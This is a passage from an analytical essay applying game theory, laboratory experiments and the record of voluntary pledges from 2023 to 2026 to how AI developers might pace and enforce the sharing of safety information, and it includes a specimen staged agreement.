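A company can't take back a finding once it has shared it with rivals. Lockwood and Thomas (1999), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two parties that can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. This helps because neither can go back on what it has already done. But it also means that either party can punish the other only by refusing to go further, and they would lose that option if they moved to full cooperation in one step.

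Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the levels of cooperation that both parties reach in each round. Let π(a, b) be a party's payoff per round when its own level is a and the other's is b, and let δ be the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. Both parties will keep to a path if, in every round t,

π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

The left side is a party's payoff if it stays at the previous level while the other takes its step and neither goes further after that. The right side is its payoff if it continues. On the most efficient path the two sides are equal in every round, so each step is as large as it can be without making it worthwhile to stop.

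When costs and benefits rise in proportion, as in the file example, each step is therefore 0.6/δ times the size of the one before. The table applies this rule to a file that costs 6 to disclose in full.

| Value of next round relative to this one (δ) | Cost of first step | Total cost of steps after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.46 | 1.98 |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 5.21 |
| 0.99 | 2.36 | 5.51 |

If δ is 0.9, each step is two-thirds as large as the last, and the developers disclose 87 per cent of their files in five rounds. If δ is 0.65, they disclose only a third in the same five rounds. At 0.6 or below, they disclose nothing. Because the steps keep shrinking without a last round, the developers don't need an extra benefit for finishing, but they also never disclose everything.

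In this example, total disclosure gets closer and closer to the whole file. Lockwood and Thomas find a less favourable result when payoffs change smoothly. As the parties approach the best level of cooperation, the joint gain from a further step shrinks to nothing, but a party that skips its own step still saves a significant amount. Cooperation therefore levels off below the best level however patient the parties are, although the shortfall becomes very small if they are very patient. Lockwood and Thomas give the example of nuclear disarmament, where each country would prefer to keep its weapons while the other destroys its own. Disarmament therefore has to be gradual, and it may never be complete.

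They also find that it helps if each party can take back a small part of its cooperation. This makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishment more severe, and the second effect is larger. If cooperation is fully reversible, patient parties can go to the best level immediately. Developers therefore have less reason to phase in audit access, which they can withdraw, than to phase in the sharing of safety methods. However, a developer that expelled its auditors because a rival had done so would remove a safeguard that protects everyone, and if it disliked being audited, it might welcome the excuse.

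### Starting small with an unknown partner

The models so far assume that each party knows how much the other would gain by cheating, but a developer dealing with a rival usually doesn't know this. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) extends earlier work by Watson on this problem. In each round of the model, a principal sets the stakes between 0 and 1, and an agent decides whether to cooperate or betray. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal ends the relationship, harms the principal and gives the agent x times the stakes. Only the agent knows x. An agent with a low x can cooperate forever, while one with a high x will betray sooner or later.

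The principal would like bad agents to reveal themselves while the stakes are low, but these agents will wait if they expect the stakes to rise quickly. Suppose cooperation at full stakes gives a payoff of 1 per round, and a payoff next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever at full stakes is then worth 10, so an agent with x = 12 will betray eventually. It gains by waiting another round if the stakes are about to rise by more than 1.9 per cent. An agent with x = 20 waits only if they are about to rise by more than 5.6 per cent. If the principal raises the stakes by 5 per cent each round, the second agent betrays immediately, but the first cooperates until the stakes stop rising. Even at that pace, the principal needs about 47 rounds to go from a tenth of full stakes to the maximum.

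In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, the stakes start low and gradually rise to the maximum, and cooperation is possible even if good agents are rare. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson finds that when partners are unsure of each other, the best equilibria separate good partners from bad ones quickly. He contrasts this with the outcome when partners can revise their plans. A schedule that the parties can't easily change may therefore help. After a few good rounds they will be tempted to skip ahead, and a bad partner that expects this has a reason to behave well until then.

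An AI developer's record of reporting minor incidents on time is therefore weak evidence that the company will report a serious one, especially if it expects other developers to trust it with more valuable information soon.

### When contributions stop too early

Some models predict that gradual contributions will fall short. In *Joint Projects Without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) consider two partners who take turns paying towards a project until it is complete. In the only equilibrium, the partners may fail to complete projects worth more than they cost. The partners can't recover what they have paid, so past payments give them no reason to continue, and each would like the other to pay more of what remains.

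Admati and Perry compare this with a subscription, in which partners pledge money and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. The outcome is then efficient. If several developers wanted to build a shared testing facility at a known price, they would do better to collect pledges for the full amount than to pay in stages and hope the others continued.

Other models of joint projects have similar results. *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* finds that groups whose members act separately abandon large worthwhile projects and take too long to complete others. *Collaboration Between and Within Groups* (Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, 2022) finds that several groups working on one project may do nothing or take turns moving it forward. An outsider who sees a company contribute nothing for a year therefore can't be sure it is free-riding.

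Progress may be slow in all of these models, but they differ in where it ends. Hua and Watson predict that cooperation with a good partner will eventually reach its maximum. Lockwood and Thomas predict that it will usually stop rising before it reaches the best level, and Admati and Perry predict that it may stop before the project is of any use. A slow first year under a new pledge would fit all three predictions, so it would be weak evidence about whether the pledge will succeed.

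### Holding back before negotiations

Parties can also delay before they have an agreement, because what they do beforehand affects the terms they can get. Suppose two developers expect to agree next year on a common system for logging incidents. If both wait, each will need to do work that costs 15. Developer A could spend 6 this year, while it is still designing its model, and avoid 9 of that cost, for a net saving of 3. But suppose the agreement will split the remaining costs equally. If A acts early, those costs fall from 30 to 21, so each developer pays 10.5 next year. A then pays 16.5 in total, more than the 15 it would pay by waiting, so it waits.

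Economists call this a hold-up problem. A holds back to get better terms in an agreement it intends to join, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary free-riding. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, The New York Times reported a similar argument during European climate negotiations in 2008. Leaders who wanted concessions said countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

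Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions that choose their own policies now and negotiate emissions later. A region that expects negotiations has two extra reasons to do little in the meantime:

- Brinkmanship: if it hasn't invested in clean technology, it will pollute more if the talks fail. This makes failure worse for the other region, which will concede more to avoid it.
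- Substitution over time: its bargaining position depends on how well off it would be if the talks failed. It would pollute more in that case, so early investment in clean technology would be less useful to it.

If each extra unit of pollution does more damage as the total rises, a region can also use its own pollution to push the other into cutting back.

Beccherle and Tirole find that delayed talks always lead to higher emissions in the second period than an immediate agreement would. Emissions can even be higher than if the regions never negotiated, because a region that expects no talks only minimizes its own costs. By analogy, a developer that expected talks on pacing might promise its customers rapid releases to make a failure of the talks more dangerous for its rivals. Announcing future talks could then be worse than announcing nothing. But the regions in the model can pay each other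 to reach the best joint outcome, which rival companies may not be able to do.

Parties may postpone talks for reasons that have little to do with tactics. Beccherle and Tirole mention that parties may lack a reliable way to measure compliance, or may hope for a more cooperative government in the other region. AI developers have similar reasons to wait if nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident, or if they expect a new government to change the rules.

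An agreement that soon expires can cause the same problem, because its members are already preparing for the next negotiation. In *Climate Contracts*, Harstad (2012) finds that when an agreement sets emission levels but cannot specify investment, countries invest too little if the agreement is short or close to its end. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, he finds that short agreements can be worse than none, but that the parties reach the best outcome if they can renegotiate. In an article from the University of Oslo, he recommends that countries make a climate agreement long and ambitious, and renegotiate it instead of letting it expire.

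### Tools against delay

**Dated milestones** help when a developer has accepted a duty but keeps putting it off. A single deadline after a year lets a developer do nothing for twelve months before anyone can object. Quarterly milestones reduce this to three. The White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is a recent example of a dated milestone. Milestones fail if a developer can meet them without doing anything useful, for example by hiring an auditor and showing it very little. Schelling pointed out that nobody can measure a promise to do something "as much as possible", so parties may have to specify something they can observe, even if it only roughly matches what they want.

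Minimum-participation clauses are meant to address developers' delay in joining. In his theory of self-enforcing treaties, the economist Scott Barrett examines when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose there are six developers, and performing a duty costs a member 5 but gives each of the six, including that member, a benefit of 2.

| Developers that perform the duty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
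|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | no outsiders |

Without a minimum-participation clause, any member can gain 3 by leaving, since it saves 5 and loses 2. If the agreement binds nobody until three developers have joined, and exactly three do, none of them wants to leave, because the agreement would collapse and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. But outsiders get 6, so every developer would rather let three others join first. If the clause requires all six, each must join to get 7, but any one company can block the agreement. That company may also doubt that the other five would really abandon the agreement, since they could get 5 each by going ahead without it, and it would then get 10. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also had a minimum-participation clause.

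In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad find another incentive to join. In their model, only large coalitions commit to long agreements, which avoid repeated hold-up problems. If a country stays out, the others may therefore sign only a short agreement and invest less, which can make joining worthwhile. Agreements can also start with a small group. In *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*, Karatayev and colleagues (2020) find in a model that moving from regional to global negotiations at the right moment works much better than using either alone or both at once.

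**Members-only information** also discourages late joining. A group could send urgent warnings to everyone, to avoid leaving outsiders in danger, but give members less urgent findings several months before publishing them. If the group counts contributions without assessing them, members can stay in good standing by sending trivial ones.

**Matching promises** are useful when each developer is willing to act but wants the other to go first. Each promises to disclose its file if the other has made the same promise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* shows that such conditional commitments can support cooperation even in a single exchange. They can also support much worse outcomes, so cooperation isn't guaranteed. The contracts in Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* take effect only if they agree with one another, and otherwise everyone is free to do as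 it likes. A developer could therefore avoid its commitment by wording its promise slightly differently from the others. The promises also need to be binding, because otherwise each developer will still want the other to go first.

**Baselines fixed before talks begin** reduce the incentive to hold back beforehand. In the logging example, suppose the agreement makes each developer responsible for its own 15, measured before the talks, and credits it with whatever it has already done. Developer A can then spend 6 early and another 6 later, for a total of 12 instead of 15, so it acts immediately. The baseline date must already have passed, since a developer that knows about a future date can wait for it. Schelling describes a related mistake from 1950, when the agency running the Marshall Plan said it would reward countries that had good policies with more aid. It hadn't set the base amounts,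 so nobody could tell afterwards whether a country had received a reward.

The parties should also agree early on what the later stages will require. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2014), in *Project design with limited commitment and teams*, find that a manager who can't commit to a project's goals has an incentive to extend them as the team makes progress. A developer that expects tougher demands after each completed stage may work slowly on the current one. But AI changes quickly, and duties that seem sensible today may be useless in three years, so the parties need a way to revise them.

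**Simultaneous disclosure through a trusted third party** removes the risk of going first, because the third party releases the files only when it has both. In the original exchange, a developer that deposits its file would then gain 4 if the other does the same, and otherwise lose only the effort of preparing the file. The arrangement fails if one developer deposits something worthless, so the third party has to be able to judge the files as well as keep them secure. It can't tell whether a developer has left out an incident that nobody else knows about.

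**Automatic penalties for missed deadlines** are meant to prevent repeated extensions. Punishing a developer after it misses a deadline may hurt everyone, so the other members will be tempted to let it off. Schelling advised leaving as little room for discretion as possible, and using a series of small penalties instead of one too severe to be believable. A donor, for example, could cut aid slightly each time a recipient misused some of it. Similarly, a developer could lose part of a bond for each week of delay. If a week's delay saves the developer 0.5 and the others notice only half of all delays, the deduction must be more than 1. If the deduction is too small, developers will treat it as a fee for being late. Automatic penalties can also encourage a developer to submit a poor report on time instead of a good one a week late.

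### A specimen agreement

The agreement below, including its dates and numbers, is only an illustration. Six developers may sign it, and it takes effect when four have done so. Each signatory pays a bond to an independent secretariat, which runs the agreement. Months are counted from the day the agreement takes effect.

| Stage | What each developer does | How others can check | What happens if it is late |
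|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident reports, from month 1 | Sends a short notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident and a full analysis within 60 days. Each quarter, it confirms that it has reported everything. | The secretariat publishes the date of each notice and analysis. | It loses 2 per cent of its bond per week. |
| 2. Audit access, from month 7 | Gives an outside auditor access to its incident logs, models and staff, on terms listed in the agreement. | The auditor publishes a list of what it saw and compares the logs with the reports from stage 1. | It loses 4 per cent of its bond per week and can't enter stage 3. |
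| 3. Shared safety methods, from month 13 | Deposits one safety method each quarter, starting with minor ones. | The secretariat tests each method and releases all of them on the same day. | It doesn't receive that quarter's methods. |

A new stage begins once four developers have met the requirements of the previous one for six months. One slow company therefore can't hold up the rest, though three can. Urgent warnings go to every developer immediately, including those that are late or haven't signed.

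Incident reports come first because incidents are frequent and reporting one is a fairly small burden, so the developers get many chances to see whether the others keep their word. Without audits, however, a company that reported nothing would look the safest. The auditor in stage 2 can review the first six months and find incidents that the company left out. Safety methods come last because rivals can use them commercially and a developer cannot take them back once it has shared them. Developers deposit methods quarterly, so one that contributes nothing can gain only a few releases' worth before the others stop.

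The agreement has no end date. Its members review it every three years, and the existing terms continue until the members agree on new ones. The agreement defines each developer's starting position as of a date before the talks began, so nobody gains by dismantling a good reporting system or postponing a new one.

Some forms of delay would remain. A developer might comply with the first two stages and then deposit methods that pass the test but are of little use. A rich company might not mind losing its bond. The stages also delay useful work, since members share no methods for the first year. Companies that already exchange information, such as the six in the Frontier Model Forum, might reasonably start at stage 3 and use the earlier stages for newcomers.

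## Experiments with people and language models

The theory so far concerns players who calculate perfectly. Laboratory experiments put real people in similar situations and pay them according to the result. Some study racing, and others test whether groups cooperate better when they contribute in steps.

### Racing with a private risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people who each ran an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also earned more points in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the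 end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Unsafe development could cause an accident, which hurt only the company responsible. A winner that had always played Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all its earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner that had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

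The table gives average earnings in points, calculated with the paper's formulas, for companies that never change their choice. The last column gives the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64% |
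| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56% |

A company that always plays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns only 5.4. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is therefore better whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a company choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe does best to match its rival, as in the assurance game. But a company can also beat a rival that always plays Safe by playing Unsafe once. Over nine rounds, this carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent even when the maximum is 90. This strategy wins because the game gives everything to a company that is half a step ahead, which real competition rarely does.

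Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They also expected people's willingness to accept risky gambles in a separate task to predict their choices in the race, but it did not.

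The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after people's behaviour had differed from the predictions, so it was not part of the preregistered comparison. People played Unsafe more often in this version, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two versions. The difference was not significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

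The paper's best-known findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the original hypotheses had failed. The clearest is that, for a player who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. A pattern this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). In the type of statistical model the researchers had preregistered, the pattern was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

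The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with slightly more Unsafe play by those who were ahead.

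Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these findings are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Every version also included a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition contributed to Unsafe play. If developers copy each other's lapses as these players seemed to, one company missing a reporting deadline could make others more likely to miss theirs, but the experiment didn't involve any reporting.

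The researchers also built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. At its main settings, it predicts Unsafe play in about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of choices at the three risk levels. People's behaviour changed far less across those levels, and the model matched it only when the researchers allowed for much more randomness. Developers might likewise respond less sharply to danger than the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model imply.

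### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-company game. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the team compared 60 sets of choices per model with the choices of 340 people. The team included both researchers from the original experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
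|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the choices into eleven common patterns and found people in all eleven. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them, although its average was almost the same as people's. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's.

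Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The first table shows that two copies following this rule earn more together than two that do the opposite. But copies of one model given the same instructions will often make the same choice, whereas a developer can't count on its rival to think the same way it does.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16 per cent of choices with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe in 84 to 87 per cent of choices. Adding competitors didn't steadily increase Unsafe play in either model. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of group size.

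Companies that were behind took more risks than leaders in some conditions but not in others. When GPT-5-nano received no instructions about its attitude to risk, it played Unsafe in 33 per cent of choices when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the instructions described a risk-seeking executive, it played Unsafe in 50 per cent of choices when last and 63 per cent when leading. This reversal may simply reflect that companies take the lead by playing Unsafe.

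Such results are doubtful evidence about companies, because a researcher could make the simulated industry careful or reckless by rewriting one sentence of the instructions. In the models that the team tested this way, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The team tested comprehension in depth only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better, but they could make sensible-looking choices without understanding the stakes.

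### A shared target with a deadline

Neither race experiment includes a shared danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues asked whether a group would reach a target through individual contributions if everyone would suffer when the group missed it.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a repeat of part of the experiment and describes the rules. Six people started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed a total of €120. If the group succeeded, everyone kept whatever they had not contributed. If it failed, they lost this money too with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

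If a group met the target by contributing equally, each person gave €20 and kept €20. If nobody contributed, each person could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. Contributing together was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Most groups failed to meet the target, and only about half succeeded even at the highest risk of 90 per cent.

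*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that the majority narrowly missed the target, the worst possible result for them. Suppose each person had given €19, leaving the group €6 short. At the highest risk, each could then expect to keep only €2.10 of the remaining €21, less than if nobody had given anything.

Waiting made success harder because each person could give at most €4 per round. A group that gave nothing for the first five rounds could reach €120 only if all six people gave the maximum in every remaining round. If they also gave nothing in the sixth round, they could no longer reach that total. Developers that postpone safety work until the danger is obvious may face a similar limit, since they can't hire and train staff quickly.

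These results are consistent with the assurance game, but Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* tested how much this knowledge matters. Players who knew the location of the dangerous threshold were almost certain to avoid crossing it, even if they didn't know how much damage crossing it would do. Uncertainty about the location turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

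This is a serious problem for pacing. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the safety threshold is, but nobody knows how capable a real AI model can become before existing safeguards fail. Developers could agree on a target they can see, such as a report within 72 hours of every incident. They would then know whether each of them had met the target, but not whether doing so was enough to prevent a disaster.

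*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in another collective-risk experiment did better when members could share their feelings and expectations. Communication helped cooperative players persist when contributions were falling short, but it had no effect on committed free-riders. Public statements by AI executives may therefore encourage developers that already want to cooperate without changing the behaviour of those that don't.

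### One round or four

*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) tested whether giving in small steps helps because people can check each other's good faith, as Schelling thought, or only when completing the project brings an extra benefit, as Marx and Matthews predicted.

In this experiment, groups of three shared a project that needed 12 chips. Each person had six chips, worth 10 cents each if kept. A chip given to the project paid 5 cents to every member, including the giver. In some groups, completing the project also paid each member a bonus of 10 cents. Some groups had one round to give chips, and others had four, with the total announced after each round.

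Suppose each member gives one chip in each of four rounds. With the bonus, a member who completes the project earns 90 cents, whereas one who stops in the last round earns 85. Without the bonus, completing the project earns only 80 cents, so stopping is better. The theory therefore predicts that groups can complete the project only if they have both four rounds and a bonus, and that selfish players will give nothing in the other versions.

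The experiment had 240 participants. They played 15 games each and changed partners after every game, so the researchers observed 300 group results in each version.

| Version | Completed projects | Average chips given by a group |
|---|---|---|
| One round, bonus | 0 of 300 | 3.02 |
| Four rounds, bonus | 38 of 300 | 6.51 |
| One round, no bonus | 1 of 300 | 2.65 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 18 of 300 | 5.16 |

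(With four rounds and a bonus, the draft paper prints an average completion rate of 10.6 per cent, but its own session figures give 12.7.)

People contributed roughly twice as much over four rounds as in the one-round game, with or without the bonus, so Marx and Matthews's explanation isn't sufficient. People were much more likely to give when their partners had given in the previous round, as Schelling would expect. But Duffy and colleagues also ran a four-round version in which nobody saw the others' contributions between rounds. People still gave more than in the one-round game, and about as much as when they could see contributions, so testing each other's good faith cannot explain the increase in that version.

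The result is somewhat encouraging for staged agreements, but even with four rounds and a bonus, 87 per cent of groups failed to complete the project. Contributions also fell with experience. In that version, groups gave an average of 8.43 chips in their first five games and 4.97 in their last five. A sharing scheme that seems to work well in its first year could weaken in the same way, although developers, unlike these players, deal with the same companies repeatedly.

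### Raising the stakes gradually

Duffy and colleagues divided one project into parts. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) gave each group a new project every round and varied the project's size. Nikolov's trial registration (2015) records 256 subjects at Renmin University of China in Beijing.

Each person could contribute either a fixed amount, called the stake, or nothing. The project paid off only if everyone contributed. Otherwise, those who had contributed lost their stake. The researchers compared three ways of reaching the same high stake, which all groups faced in rounds 7 to 12.

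| Stakes in the first six rounds | Groups that succeeded in the twelfth round |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low, followed by a sudden jump | 33.3% |
| Rising gradually | 61.1% |

Starting with small stakes helped, but raising them slowly helped more, seemingly because of what people came to expect of one another. A successful project returned twice the stake, so whatever the size of the stake, someone indifferent to risk should contribute if they think there is more than a 50 per cent chance that everyone else will. In a second experiment, people were asked how likely they thought the others were to contribute. They updated these beliefs after each round and acted on them.

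Ye and colleagues' game supports the idea that developers should practise on minor disclosures before exchanging valuable ones. It doesn't test Hua and Watson's warning that a partner may behave well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal profitable. Nobody could gain by betraying the group in the game, because nobody received anything from the project unless everyone contributed. A developer that withholds its own findings, however, can still use everyone else's.

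Evidence from games that reward free-riding is less favourable to gradual approaches. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play a two-round prisoner's dilemma and varied the share of the total stakes in each round. Starting with smaller stakes worked best, but Ye and colleagues note that cooperation in the high-stakes round was still low. They also describe an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen in which a subsidy for contributing to a public good worked better when it increased quickly. If cooperation has already failed, a government may therefore do better to introduce a generous safe harbour all at once than to extend legal protection slowly.

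Trust built in one group only partly carried over to another. After the twelfth round, Ye and colleagues mixed people from all three versions into new groups. Those who had experienced gradually rising stakes were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute, but they became less willing when their new partners didn't do the same. A scheme that admits many late joiners at once could have this problem. Ye and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Weber, which found that groups coordinated better when they grew slowly than when they started large.

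### Small stakes and no disclosure decision

The sums in these experiments were tiny by a company's standards. A player in the AI race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and participants in Duffy and colleagues' experiment earned about $15. Larger stakes could make people more careful or make betrayal more tempting, so we can't assume that companies would cooperate more or less than these players did.

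Players in the AI race game and in Duffy and colleagues' experiment were also anonymous and had no reputation, investors or lawyers to think about. In the AI race game, they saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a real developer may not know what a competitor has just done.

None of these experiments lets rivals choose when to disclose safety information. Players instead decide how fast to develop a technology or how much money to give, and neither decision is quite like reporting a flaw. Someone who gives money late can still give the same amount, but a warning may be worthless after the accident has happened.

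Researchers could test disclosure with a fairly simple game in which two players run competing companies and each occasionally discovers a flaw that both products share. A player can warn the other immediately, warn them later, or say nothing. Warning the rival costs money but prevents an accident that could reduce both players' earnings. In some groups, every player would receive their rival's warnings, while in others, only players who had shared their own would receive them. If players who waited earned more in the first kind of group but not in the second, that would be evidence that delay is profitable because of free-riding. The researchers could then add a deadline, or lower the cost of disclosure after a few rounds, to see whether players wait for better terms.

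## Developers' record on pledges made from 2023 to mid-2026

Unlike the players in those experiments, AI developers have had to decide whether to disclose information since July 2023, when seven of them made the first in a series of promises to governments.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated eight commitments with the White House. The second was to "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards (Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*). Each company would also set up or join a forum for developing shared standards.

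The commitments had no deadline. Companies were to start at once and continue until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. Eight companies had joined the original signatories in September 2023, and Apple had joined in July 2024. The researchers took 30 duties word for word from the commitments. For each duty, they gave a company a 1 if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and a 0 otherwise. News reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers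 scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13.3. (The paper's text and tables disagree about how well Palantir protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is why the average for weight security is 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results.)

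Information sharing had four indicators, and companies averaged 53 per cent on them.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum or similar body | 16 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |

All 16 passed the third indicator just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Without that indicator, the average falls to 37.5 per cent. The two companies that passed the second indicator, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements allowing the institute to test their models. Those agreements show that the companies had a channel for sharing information, but not how much they shared.

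Some companies judged their own compliance more favorably than Wang and colleagues did. Meta, for example, said it had fulfilled the sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, a separate commitment.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 for the eight that signed that September. The two higher-scoring groups largely overlap, because six of the July signatories later belonged to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September group's average. The scores therefore don't show that signing early made companies more diligent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

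A low score is also weak evidence that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that privately warned a rival about a flaw could have kept its word and still scored zero.

In November 2023, four developers agreed at the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park to let government testers examine models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This promise was easier to check because the institute knew whether it had received access.

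### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the next major pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In it, the company had to define intolerable levels of risk and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If a company couldn't keep the risk below those levels, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

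The signatories also agreed to work toward information sharing, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details they couldn't publish. Neither pledge had a deadline.

Four more organisations joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due. Soon after the deadline, the non-profit evaluator METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the status of all 20 signatories.

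| Published by the time of METR's list | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft | xAI |
| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

A developer could publish a framework on time and still fall short of the pledge. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories had fallen short on at least one component, according to EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta was among them, although it had published a framework.

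Nvidia published soon afterwards, but few others followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025 and the same number in its December edition. In June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its safety index, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. The other signatories could criticise them, but the agreement contained no penalty.

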